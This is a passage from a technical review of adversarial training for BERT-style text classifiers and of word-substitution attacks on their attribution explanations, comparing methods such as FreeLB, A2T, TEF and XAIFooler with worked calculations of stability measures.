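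*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) also uses the intermediate points. Computing the gradient for the embeddings also gives the gradient for the model's weights, with almost no extra computation. FreeLB starts from a small random shift, stores the weight gradient at each of the $K$ steps, and updates the weights once with the average. This is like training on a batch $K$ times larger, with copies of each text at different distances from the original. The method shifts only the word vectors, not BERT's position and segment vectors.

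FreeLB raised BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. To measure robustness, Zhu and colleagues searched a small region of embedding space around each text for the largest rise in loss. On a paraphrase-detection task, the median rise was 0.0102 for the standard model and 0.0036 for the FreeLB model. They argue that this attack is stronger than one confined to real text because it can reach points that don't correspond to any sentence. But a real synonym may lie well outside the region, in which case the training never covers it.

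### Swapping words: the A2T algorithm

Word-substitution training avoids that problem by training on actual sentences, but it faces a much harder search. With 20 possible substitutes for each word, a ten-word sentence has $21^{10} - 1$ altered versions, or nearly 17 trillion. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made the search cheap enough to run during training. They call their method A2T, for "attacking to training". It alters a text as follows:

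1. Run the text through the classifier once and compute the gradient of the loss for each word's embedding. Score each word by the L1 norm of its gradient, averaging over the pieces of split words.
2. Start with the highest-scored word and look up its 20 nearest neighbours in a table of counter-fitted word vectors, which researchers have adjusted so that synonyms lie close together.
3. Discard any neighbour that is a different part of speech or whose vector has a cosine similarity below 0.8 with the original word's. Discard it too if the changed text falls below 0.9 similarity with the original, as judged by DistilBERT, a small version of BERT.
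4. Insert the remaining candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label.
5. Stop if the classifier now gives a wrong answer. Otherwise go on to the next word, until 10% of the words have changed or the search has queried the classifier 200 times.

The score in step 1 is gradient saliency, computed on the loss instead of the class score. A2T therefore uses an attribution map to choose which words to attack, and trains the model most heavily on changes to the map's highest-ranked words.

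Training begins with one epoch, or pass through the data, on unaltered text. Three adversarial epochs follow. Before each one, the algorithm shuffles the training set and attacks one text after another until it has successful adversarial examples equal to 20% of the set. It skips texts on which the attack fails. The model then trains on the original and adversarial examples together, with equal weight on the two losses:

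$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\big[L(F_\theta(s), y) + L(F_\theta(A(s)), y)\big]$$

where $A(s)$ is the altered text. Later methods such as FLAT and FAR add a term for the explanation. Attacking more than 20% of the data did not make the model more robust in Yoo and Qi's tests.

A2T is faster than TextFooler mostly because of how it ranks words. TextFooler, an older attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the classifier's confidence drops, which takes one query per word. It then swaps in neighbours from counter-fitted vectors, as A2T does, and checks that the meaning is preserved with a larger sentence encoder. It needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. Ranking by gradient cut this to 8,760 seconds, and the full A2T attack took 5,988.

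### Synonym vectors or a masked language model

Yoo and Qi also tried a variant, A2T-MLM, that takes its substitutes from a masked language model, such as BERT, which predicts a hidden word from its context. These substitutes fit the sentence better than those from a synonym table, but they may not preserve the original word's meaning. In "the film was good", for example, "bad" fits as well as "great". If a swap reverses the meaning and the training label stays the same, the classifier learns to ignore the difference.

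The accuracy figures are consistent with this problem. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy rose from 93.97% to 94.49% with synonym vectors and fell to 93.05% with the masked language model. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 90.29% to 90.16% with synonym vectors and to 87.87% with the masked language model. Across four datasets and two models, synonym-vector training improved ordinary accuracy in six of eight cases. The effect on robustness was less uniform. Against TextFooler on IMDB, BERT was more robust when trained with synonym vectors, but RoBERTa, a BERT variant with longer pretraining, was more robust when trained with the masked language model.

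Synonym vectors are the safer choice for research on explanations. A model that has learned to ignore some changes of meaning could have very stable maps just because it no longer responds to words that should affect its predictions.

### How robust A2T models are

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against BERT before and after A2T training, for long film reviews (IMDB), one-sentence film reviews (MR), business reviews (Yelp) and SNLI. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) is another attack from 2019. It takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and orders the swaps by combining how much each word matters to the prediction with how much its best substitute lowers the correct class's probability.

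| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T, as used in training | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |

A2T works well against its own attack. Against the other two, it helps noticeably only on IMDB, and on Yelp the trained model is slightly easier for TextFooler to fool. On IMDB, training also cut the success rate of PSO, a slower search that uses a different dictionary and wasn't part of the training, from 43.8% to 16.5%.

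Part of the gap arises because A2T accepts only close synonyms and changes at most 10% of the words, whereas TextFooler has no such cap and accepts looser matches. Some of TextFooler's successes may therefore be sentences whose meaning changed. The 10% cap may also explain why IMDB benefits most. It allows about 24 swaps in a review of average length but only two in a 20-word sentence, so training on short texts covers much less variety. A study of explanations that uses A2T models is therefore most reliable with long texts and edits within A2T's limits.

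The same models look far more robust when tested on texts that were altered to fool a different model. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled the standard BERT on IMDB, and the A2T-trained model classified 94% of them correctly. But TextFooler succeeded 66% of the time when run directly against the A2T-trained model. Altered texts that fool one model often don't fool another, so a fair comparison has to run the attack anew on each model. The same should hold for attacks on explanations.

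Training on ordinary rewritten texts also gives some of the benefit of training on adversarial examples. Yoo and Qi trained control models on a similar number of extra texts produced by ordinary rewriting, such as translating a review into German and back. On IMDB, translation reduced the A2T attack's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%, and another rewriting method reduced it to 29.5%. A study that compares only a standard and an adversarially trained model cannot separate the effect of adversarial examples from that of more varied data.

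Yoo and Qi also measured how far BERT's vector for the whole text moves when an attack alters the words. It moved less in the A2T-trained models for all six attacks and all four datasets. This gives some reason to expect more stable maps, although a map also depends on how the output responds to each word. A2T models also scored somewhat higher on a masking test of their LIME explanations.

### How robust shifted-embedding models are

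*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares the main training methods on BERT under the same attacks. The attacks could change at most 10% of the words on IMDB and 30% on AG News, a collection of short news items sorted by topic. The models were trained without access to the attacks' synonyms. The table gives accuracy on unaltered text, then accuracy under TextFooler.

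| Training | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.5 / 19.1 | 92.1 / 10.3 |
| Adversarial sentences added to the data | 94.4 / 38.6 | 91.9 / 19.0 |
| PGD | 94.7 / 24.8 | 93.2 / 26.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 / 31.6 | 93.0 / 29.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 / 51.5 | 93.2 / 45.3 |
| ASCC (convex hull) | 92.3 / 28.2 | 87.8 / 19.4 |
| SAFER (certified) | 94.3 / 31.8 | 91.5 / 39.5 |

FreeLB++, their own modification, lets the shift grow by removing the limit $\varepsilon$ and taking 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The size of the region also mattered in a separate test with PGD, where accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to 45.2% with $\varepsilon = 1$, with no loss on unaltered text. This fits the suspicion that small regions leave out real synonyms. But against BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model, FreeLB++ scored lower on AG News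 than ordinary FreeLB (41.8% versus 43.9%).

On IMDB, FreeLB++ cut TextFooler's success rate from 88.8% to 51.0%, a larger drop than A2T achieved, though under different limits on the attacker. So training on shifted embeddings, which don't correspond to actual text, can protect against changes to real text at least as well as training on swapped words. Ordinary accuracy peaked at 5 steps and robustness at 30, so a model tuned for accuracy, as in most early work on embedding-space training, will usually be less robust than it could be.

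Convex-hull training, used by ASCC, lets each word's vector move anywhere among the vectors of its synonyms, including their weighted averages. The region has real words at its corners, but it depends on the synonym list. ASCC's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.2% to 39.0% when Li, Xu and colleagues gave it the attacker's list. Certified training aims to prove that no permitted swap changes the prediction. Some methods do this by pushing upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. SAFER instead averages the model's output over many randomly altered copies of the text. Two recent papers on guarantees against word substitution, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026), work with bounds on how much the output can change when the input changes.

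Embedding-space training did much worse in a more recent benchmark. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, ran TextFooler with its default settings, with no cap on the share of words changed. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, BERT's accuracy under attack was 6.6% with standard training, 8.7% with PGD and 8.6% with FreeLB. For RoBERTa, FreeLB lowered it from 7.8% to 6.4%. PGD also made RoBERTa's training on this dataset 6.3 times slower, and FreeLB 2.6 times slower.

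Wang and Lin used weaker training as well as a stronger attacker. They took five steps of length 0.03 from a starting shift of at most 0.05, so the total shift could not exceed 0.2, well below the nominal limit of 1. They did not test the longer search of FreeLB++. Their results are stronger evidence against the default settings than against the whole approach, but many published "adversarially trained" models probably resemble theirs.

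### Robustness that is only apparent

The best method in Wang and Lin's benchmark divides the logits by a constant, called the temperature, during training and uses no adversarial examples. It reached 41.6% accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2, and a version that adjusts the temperature to the model's uncertainty reached 43.3%. Both added only about 10% to the training time.

Such gains need checking, because Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that a model with badly distorted confidence can look robust when the distortion only masks the signal an attack needs. If a classifier reports 100.0% confidence whichever word is swapped, a greedy search can't identify which swap brings it closer to an error, even though a harmful combination may exist. The attacker can restore the signal by rescaling the logits at test time,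 and Raina and colleagues recommend including this step in every robustness test. Wang and Lin report results under the attacks' default settings, so it is uncertain how much of the temperature method's advantage would survive rescaling.

Li, Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in SAFER. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the logits of its altered copies and 78.6% when it took a vote among them. They attribute the difference mainly to voting's near-certain outputs, which give the attack no signal to guide its search.

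When a probability is stuck near 100%, its gradient is close to zero for every word, as it was in the capped toy classifier once the output levelled off. A falsely robust model can therefore have faint or erratic gradient maps that reveal little about how truly robust models behave. Computing the maps from logits reduces this problem, and rescaling the logits before an attack helps to detect false robustness.

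### Larger models and partial training

Work from 2024 to 2026 has extended adversarial training to much larger classifiers, but mostly against a different kind of attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) replaced the output layer of Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models with a classification layer. They then adversarially trained versions with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as spam detection and film-review sentiment. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends ten tokens to the unchanged text. It uses gradients to shortlist single-token changes, keeps the best one and repeats.

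In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. The protection carried over to a weaker attack that also appends tokens. When the attacker instead inserted the tokens near the end of the text, larger models kept most of their protection, but no model was reliably protected against tokens placed at the beginning.

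A second change is to train only a small part of the model. LoRA, a common way to adapt large models, freezes the original weights and learns small matrices that modify them. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, combined LoRA and similar methods with a one-step shift that moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

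For $g = (3, 4)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this gives $\delta = (1, 1)$ and a rise in loss of 7, the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This kind of limit favoured sparse maps in image classifiers, unlike the limit on total length in Miyato's method and FreeLB. But Cohen and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to only 0.0001, which gives a total length of about 0.012 for a 20-word text with 768 numbers per word. That is close to the smallest region Li, Xu and colleagues tested, and that region gave little protection.

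With few training examples from Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, the method raised the accuracy of DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, by 23.6 percentage points under LoRA. When the researchers trained all the weights, the gain was 1.3 points. On test questions with randomly replaced, deleted or swapped words, the LoRA gains were 17 to 19 points. These gains were smaller than on clean questions, so the noise lowered accuracy more with the method than without it. The method mainly helped the model learn the task from little data, and that alone could change its attribution maps. Cohen and colleagues also trained on typing errors chosen with the gradient. On a task about relations between words, this raised accuracy on text with a deleted letter from 60.7% to 65.1%.

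Adversarial training tends to protect a model mainly against alterations similar to those used in training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that assign scores to texts, such as search rankers. Neither PGD training nor training against token-changing attacks like GCG reliably protected these models against inserted content, and training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains. A large classifier trained against appended tokens may therefore still respond quite differently to two synonyms, and its low attack success rate can't be used to predict how its word scores will change when one synonym replaces the other.

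## Testing stability: attacks that change the explanation but not the prediction

An explanation attack edits a text so that its attribution map changes as much as possible while the predicted class stays the same. Researchers use these attacks to measure stability, much as they use TextFooler to measure the robustness of predictions.

These attacks were first used on image classifiers. As Sarpong and Commey recount, a barely visible change to an image can alter its gradient map almost arbitrarily and leave the prediction nearly the same. The usual explanation is that networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, have an output made of flat pieces that meet at creases. Crossing a crease barely changes the output but abruptly changes its slope, which is what a gradient map shows. BERT's units are smoother, so its slope changes gradually. However, a synonym swap moves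 a word's vector much further than the tiny shifts used on images.

### Five attacks and one procedure

Published attacks on text mostly follow the same steps. They rank the words by how promising they are as targets for replacement, then take each word in turn. They try several substitutes, discard any that change the predicted class, recompute the attribution map for the others, and keep the substitute that changes the map most. They stop once they have replaced a fixed share of the words.

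*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced ExplainFooler, which attacks IG and LIME. TextExplanationFooler (TEF), by Ivankay and colleagues, attacks gradient saliency, IG and attention weights. TEF has two successors. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) introduced TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA). *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) adapted the attack to medical text. XAIFooler, introduced in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023), attacks only LIME.

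| Attack | Goal | Words it tries first | Substitutes | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainFooler | Largest L2 distance between the maps, or largest shift in their "location of mass" | Those whose deletion changes the prediction most | 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | Up to 50% of words; same part of speech; sentence-similarity check |
| TEF | Lowest Pearson correlation between the maps | Those whose removal changes the map most | 15 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | Up to 40% of words; same part of speech |
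| TEA | As TEF | As TEF | 15 suggestions from DistilBERT | Up to 40% of words |
| DARE | Largest cosine distance between the maps | Those with the largest gradient of the map's change | Suggestions from a language model suited to the field | A set share of words; same set of predicted labels |
| XAIFooler | Lowest rank-biased overlap between the maps | Those whose deletion changes the prediction most, leaving out LIME's top words | Near neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | 10% of words, or three in short texts; same part of speech; sentence-similarity check |

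All five leave stop words such as "the" unchanged. The location of mass is the average word position in the sentence, weighted by each word's attribution score.

TEF ranks words by setting each word's embedding to zero and recomputing the map. The ranking mattered less than the choice of substitute. TEF did only slightly worse when it took words in random order, but it lost most of its advantage when it picked synonyms at random. DARE ranks words with a gradient instead, so it doesn't have to recompute the map for every word. This saves a lot of time on hospital discharge summaries, which average 2,500 words. To choose a source of substitutes, Ivankay and colleagues hid words and checked how often each language model's top five predictions included the hidden word. On the discharge summaries, the rate was 58% for DistilBERT and 87% for Clinical-Longformer, a model trained on such summaries.

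These searches test very few of the possible substitutions. If each word has 15 substitutes, a 45-word news item has about 7.5 billion versions with exactly four words replaced. TEF would compute roughly 105 maps: 45 to rank the words and 60 to try substitutes for four of them. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on stability, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of stability. Ivankay and colleagues say DARE's main risk is that a stronger attack could still alter maps that withstood it.

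Greedy search can also make changes that add little. In an example from *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024), an attack replaced four words and lowered the similarity of two LIME explanations to 26.5%. One of those replacements, "play" to "toy", lowered it to 28.9% on its own. A follow-up, *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025), examines alternatives to greedy search for this reason.

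### Comparing two maps by hand

Suppose an attacker changes "a warm and funny film" to "a warm and funny movie", and the scores change as follows.

| | a | warm | and | funny | film / movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| After | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

"Warm" falls from first place to third, and the other two content words each move up one place. The common measures give quite different values for this change.

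| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Sum of the products of paired scores, divided by the lengths of the two maps: 37 / 50 | 0.74 |
| Pearson correlation | The same after subtracting each map's mean, 2.4: 8.2 / 21.2 | 0.39 |
| Spearman correlation | $1 - 6\sum \delta_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $\delta_i$ is the change in rank: $1 - 36/120$ | 0.70 |
| Kendall correlation | Pairs of words in the same order minus pairs in reversed order, over all pairs: (8 − 2) / 10 | 0.60 |
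| Top-1, top-2 and top-3 overlap | Share of the highest-scored words that stay in the group | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$ | Average of the top-1, top-2, top-3, … overlaps, with weights that shrink by a factor $p$ at each step | 0.38 and 0.86 |

Cosine similarity can be misleading for maps without negative scores, such as attention weights or gradient saliency. Two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, because the products of their scores are never negative and so can't cancel out. IG scores can be negative, so unrelated IG maps can have a similarity near zero. Pearson correlation avoids the problem by subtracting each map's mean.

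None of these measures takes into account how much the text changed. Ivankay and colleagues therefore proposed a robustness constant, the largest ratio of attribution change to text change:

$$r(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}} \frac{d\big(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)}$$

As before, $\tilde{s}$ ranges over altered texts with the same predicted class, and $d$ is half of one minus the correlation or cosine similarity of the maps. The text distance $d_s$ is usually one minus the similarity that a sentence encoder assigns to the two texts. A high $r(s)$ means low stability. (The TEA paper calls this constant $k$, and the TEF paper had used $r$ for a quantity that runs the other way.)

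In the example, $d = (1 - 0.39)/2 = 0.31$. If the encoder gives the two sentences a similarity of 0.95, the ratio is 0.31 / 0.05, or about 6. It would be about 1.5 at a similarity of 0.80 and about 15 at 0.98, so small differences in similarity can change the constant a lot. The published definition also halves the text distance, but the values in both the TEA and DARE papers fit the unhalved version, so the printed formula gives constants about twice as large as those reported.

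### Results on standard models

Sinha and colleagues tested ExplainFooler on the film-review sentences of SST-2. As a baseline, they picked altered sentences at random. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the original map, first for the random picks and then for the attack with the L2 goal. They counted negative correlations as zero.

| Share of words changed | IG, DistilBERT | IG, RoBERTa | LIME, DistilBERT | LIME, RoBERTa |
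|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.80 / 0.65 | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.59 |
| 20–30% | 0.59 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.52 |
| 40–50% | 0.47 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.54 / 0.55 |

Random swaps account for more than half of the drop in every cell, so a correlation of 0.65 after an attack is hard to interpret without the random baseline. The share of words changed matters just as much, and comparisons between models should use the same share. The rows also cover partly different sentences, since one changed word is less than 10% of a sentence only if the sentence has more than ten words. On AG News, IG maps for DistilBERT were more stable, with correlations of 0.86 after random swaps and 0.81 after an attack when less than 10% of the words changed.

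Ivankay and colleagues tested TEF on six kinds of classifier and five datasets, and it lowered correlations more than random swaps did in every case. No architecture was clearly more stable than the others under gradient saliency or IG. Attention weights seemed more stable in transformers than in an older type of network, though BERT's later layers were less stable than its earlier ones.

TEF's altered texts also worked against models and attribution methods other than the ones they were made to attack. With about 10% of the words changed, some of these transferred attacks lowered the correlation by about 0.4 more than random swaps did, though direct attacks were stronger. A fixed list of common replacements, which an attacker can apply without querying the model, also did better than random swaps.

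TEA produced more fluent texts than TEF and changed the maps more. When a sentence encoder measured the text distance, TEA's robustness constant, averaged over different shares of changed words, was 30% to 50% higher than TEF's for most combinations of model and attribution method. One review in the test data reads "press the delete key". TEF changed "press" to "newspaper", and the maps before and after the change had a correlation of 0.60. TEA changed it to "hit", which keeps the meaning, and the correlation fell to −0.05. The classifier was 95% confident in "negative" after either change.

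Ivankay and colleagues used DARE to attack classifiers for cancer-research abstracts, patients' drug reviews and discharge summaries. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and altered maps, with $r(s)$ in brackets. DeepLIFT, like IG, compares the input with a baseline.

| Method | Cancer abstracts | Drug reviews | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.67 (0.76) | 0.89 (0.69) | 0.35 (3.1) |
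| DeepLIFT | −0.09 (2.6) | 0.25 (4.1) | 0.08 (2.9) |
| IG | 0.06 (2.2) | 0.48 (3.3) | 0.00 (2.8) |
| Attention | 0.66 (0.77) | 0.72 (2.1) | 0.70 (0.94) |

IG was far more stable on drug reviews than on cancer abstracts when measured by cosine similarity, but less stable when measured by the robustness constant. The order reverses because the attack changed the meaning of the drug reviews less. Using an encoder trained on medical text, the similarity between altered and original texts was 0.92 for the reviews and 0.79 for the abstracts. The apparent stability of attention is also doubtful, since unrelated attention maps could have cosine similarities of around 0.7 too.

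Other kinds of edit can also disturb a map. In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) attacked the IG maps of a RoBERTa classifier on SST-2. Misspellings changed the map substantially for 86% of the sentences, synonyms for 67%, changes of word form such as tense for about 40%, and deletions for 32%. These percentages are not a fair comparison of the edits, because the misspellings targeted the highest-scored word and the deletions targeted the lowest-scored ones.

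Rationalization models first select a few words as the rationale and then classify the text from those words. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) attacks these models by inserting a short trigger text that changes the selected words but not the prediction. The selection was easier to manipulate when the model used BERT as its encoder or was trained on rationales marked by people.

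### LIME's own noise

Burger and colleagues (2023) measured how much LIME's explanations change when the text stays the same. They varied the number of random deletions from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one produced with the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82% on short tweets, 84% on descriptions of medical symptoms and 71.5% on IMDB reviews. Changes in LIME's explanations under attack have to be judged against this baseline.

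They criticise ExplainFooler's LIME results on these grounds, because Sinha and colleagues used only 500 deletions per explanation. The same noise also affects the random baseline, but probably less. An attack that computes a noisy map for each of 50 substitutes and keeps the most different one tends to select an unusual random draw along with a harmful word. Recomputing LIME on the final text with fresh random deletions would remove the advantage the attack gains from these unusual draws.

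XAIFooler used 1,500 to 4,500 deletions, depending on the length of the texts. The table gives the share of BERT's top words that stayed at the top after the attack, counting the top five words for IMDB, three for symptoms and two for tweets. The "location of mass" column gives results for the same attack with that measure as its goal.

| Dataset (average length) | No change to the text | Random swaps | Location of mass | XAIFooler |
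|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (230 words) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Symptoms (29 words) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Tweets (11 words) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.71 with XAIFooler's rival L2 goal, 0.90 with location of mass | 0.71 |

On IMDB and the symptom descriptions, XAIFooler changed the top words clearly more than noise or random swaps did. On tweets, it did little better than random swaps and no better than the same attack with an L2 goal. An attack targeting the location of mass, one of ExplainFooler's two goals, changed the top words less than LIME's own noise did. The average position of the scores can shift without their order changing, so a large shift in the location of mass does not imply a different explanation.

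*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) found SHAP more stable than LIME and Anchor, which explains predictions with simple rules. This is partly because the version of SHAP it tested groups words by a fixed procedure. SHAP's lead was smaller when the documents were changed slightly.

### When the measure decides the result

An attack on a prediction succeeds when the class changes, but for an attack on an explanation, the researcher must define success by choosing a similarity measure and a threshold. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the results depend on this choice. The researchers attacked LIME explanations of a DistilBERT classifier and counted an attack as successful if the similarity fell to 50%. They then recalculated the similarities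 of the successful attacks, counting a synonym as a partial match for the word it had replaced. These are the success rates on the symptom descriptions.

| Measure | Exact matches only | Synonyms as partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% |
| "Kendall" distance | 100% | 96% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 8% | 0% |

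The Jaccard index divides the number of words that two explanations share by the number of distinct words across both. In the "film" and "movie" example, the two lists share four of six distinct words, so the index is 0.67. It would be 0.67 even if every score had stayed the same. Spearman's footrule has a similar problem because it adds up changes in rank and penalizes missing words. Comparing scores position by position, as in the hand calculation, avoids this problem as long as every swap replaces one word with one word.

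The paper's "Kendall" formula counts the positions at which the two ranked lists have different words, whereas Kendall's correlation counts pairs of words in reversed order. If the lowest-ranked of five words moves to the top, all five positions differ, but only four of the ten pairs reverse. The near-total success rate under the paper's formula therefore doesn't show that the usual Kendall correlation is unsuitable.

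The rule for combining the scores of word pieces can also make an explanation appear to change. Sinha and colleagues kept the score with the largest absolute value, because scores with opposite signs can cancel when averaged. LIME can produce a similar effect because it treats all occurrences of a word as one feature. In a tweet that already contained "thinking", XAIFooler changed "think" to "thinking", and that word moved from fifth place to first.

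### Swaps that should change the explanation

An explanation attack is evidence of instability only if the original and altered texts should have similar explanations. Many published examples fail this condition. In one TEF example, "Rumsfeld" became "Clinton" in a news item, and the correlation between the two explanations fell to −0.07. TEF most often replaced "Reuters" with "Goldman" and "oil" with "tar". Such words are close together in the counter-fitted vectors, and the part-of-speech check does not exclude them.

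Substitutes from masked language models can also change the meaning, as with A2T-MLM. TEA turned "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" into a headline about the playoffs and the Steelers, and a sentence encoder still rated the two texts 0.97 similar. The correlation fell to 0.02 and the robustness constant was 14.9, but the new headline contains different facts. In a cancer abstract, DARE changed the "Warburg effect" in "tumor cells" to the "Pasteur effect" in "living cells". The classifier identifies which aspects of cancer an abstract covers, so a faithful map could well differ between these two versions.

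Stricter success thresholds make the problem worse because they require more swaps. In an example from Burger and colleagues, changing "pain relievers" to "agony relievers" was enough to reduce the similarity of two LIME explanations to 60%. Reducing it to 30% took seven swaps. In that version, the patient "strived" taking the agony relievers, which "don't appears to aiding much".

How well an attack demonstrates instability also depends on which words it may replace. ExplainFooler starts with the words that matter most to the prediction, and replacing one of those naturally changes the explanation. XAIFooler therefore leaves LIME's top words in place. One of its attacks replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" in a description of symptoms, and the word "joint", from "joint pain", dropped from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking. This is better evidence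 of instability than the "agony relievers" example, because the two swaps hardly affect the meaning and neither replaces a word that dropped.

Finally, the classifier's output can change a lot even when the predicted class stays the same. ExplainFooler turned "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick". DistilBERT still predicted "negative", but its confidence fell from 98% to 57%, so the evidence for "negative" had almost disappeared, and a faithful map should reflect that. The 2024 evaluation of text detectors likewise notes that, in its own stability test, some rewordings keep the label but should change the explanation. Limiting the change in confidence as well as in class would exclude the clearest of these cases. Having people check a sample of the swaps would catch many of the changed names and facts that sentence encoders miss.

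## Finding the cause when an explanation changes

When a synonym swap changes an attribution map but not the prediction, the cause may be the classifier or the attribution method. Adversarial training changes only the classifier, so whether it can help depends on which of the two caused the change.

### A score that either of two words can supply

Suppose the "positive" score of a two-word review is $\max(a, b)$, where $a$ is the evidence from the first word and $b$ the evidence from the second. With $a = 2.0$ and $b = 1.9$, the score is 2.0 and all the gradient saliency is on the first word. Replacing the first word with a synonym lowers $a$ to 1.8. The score falls only to 1.9, but all the saliency moves to the second word. Both saliency maps are faithful, as with the earlier "Posting" and "Host" classifier.

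The same swap affects other methods' explanations differently. The table is for the case where $a$ and $b$ are linear in their words' embeddings and zero when the word is missing.

| Scores for first / second word | Before | After | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, and IG with a zero baseline | 2.0 / 0 | 0 / 1.9 | 0 |
| LIME with equal weights, and SHAP | 1.05 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.99 |
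| Fall in the score when one deletes the word | 0.1 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 |

LIME's scores barely change because LIME also uses texts with one word missing, where the remaining word alone produces the score. The ranking still reverses, so top-1 overlap would be zero for every method in the table. Every row uses the same classifier and the same swap, but the instability ranges from total to negligible depending on the method and the measure.

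Training on predictions doesn't penalise the jump itself. If the score is the log-odds of "positive", the swap raises the usual log loss only from 0.127 to 0.139, and training can penalise only that small rise. Robust training may even favour this kind of classifier, because an attacker who changes only the first word can't push the score below 1.9. A classifier that relied on the first word alone would have no such protection.

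### Gradient size and gradient direction

The same gap between predictions and explanations appears in the mathematics of embedding-space training. For a small shift $\delta$ of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, the worst loss is approximately

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(X + \delta) \approx L(X) + \varepsilon \lVert \nabla L(X) \rVert$$

*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) derives this from a first-order expansion. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) uses the same expansion to show that training on equal parts original and shifted inputs amounts to adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\lVert \nabla L \rVert$. To first order, adversarial training penalises only the size of the gradient.

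Training with a penalty on the loss gradient can lower the penalty by raising the probability of the correct class, without changing how the score depends on the words. If $f$ is the log-odds of the correct class and $p$ is its probability, the loss gradient has length $(1 - p)\lVert \nabla f \rVert$. Raising $p$ from 0.88 to 0.95 more than halves the penalty even if $\nabla f$ stays the same.

Rank correlations and cosine similarity depend on the proportions between the word scores in a map, not on the map's overall size. How far these proportions move depends on curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. Suppose two words have gradients of 1.0 and 0.5, and a swap changes them by −0.2 and +0.2. The new values are 0.8 and 0.7, so the order stays the same and the cosine similarity is 0.97. If training shrinks the original gradients to 0.25 and 0.125 but leaves the curvature unchanged,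 the same swap gives 0.05 and 0.325. The map is now less stable, because the order reverses and the similarity falls to 0.58. If the curvature shrinks in proportion to the gradients, the similarity stays at 0.97.

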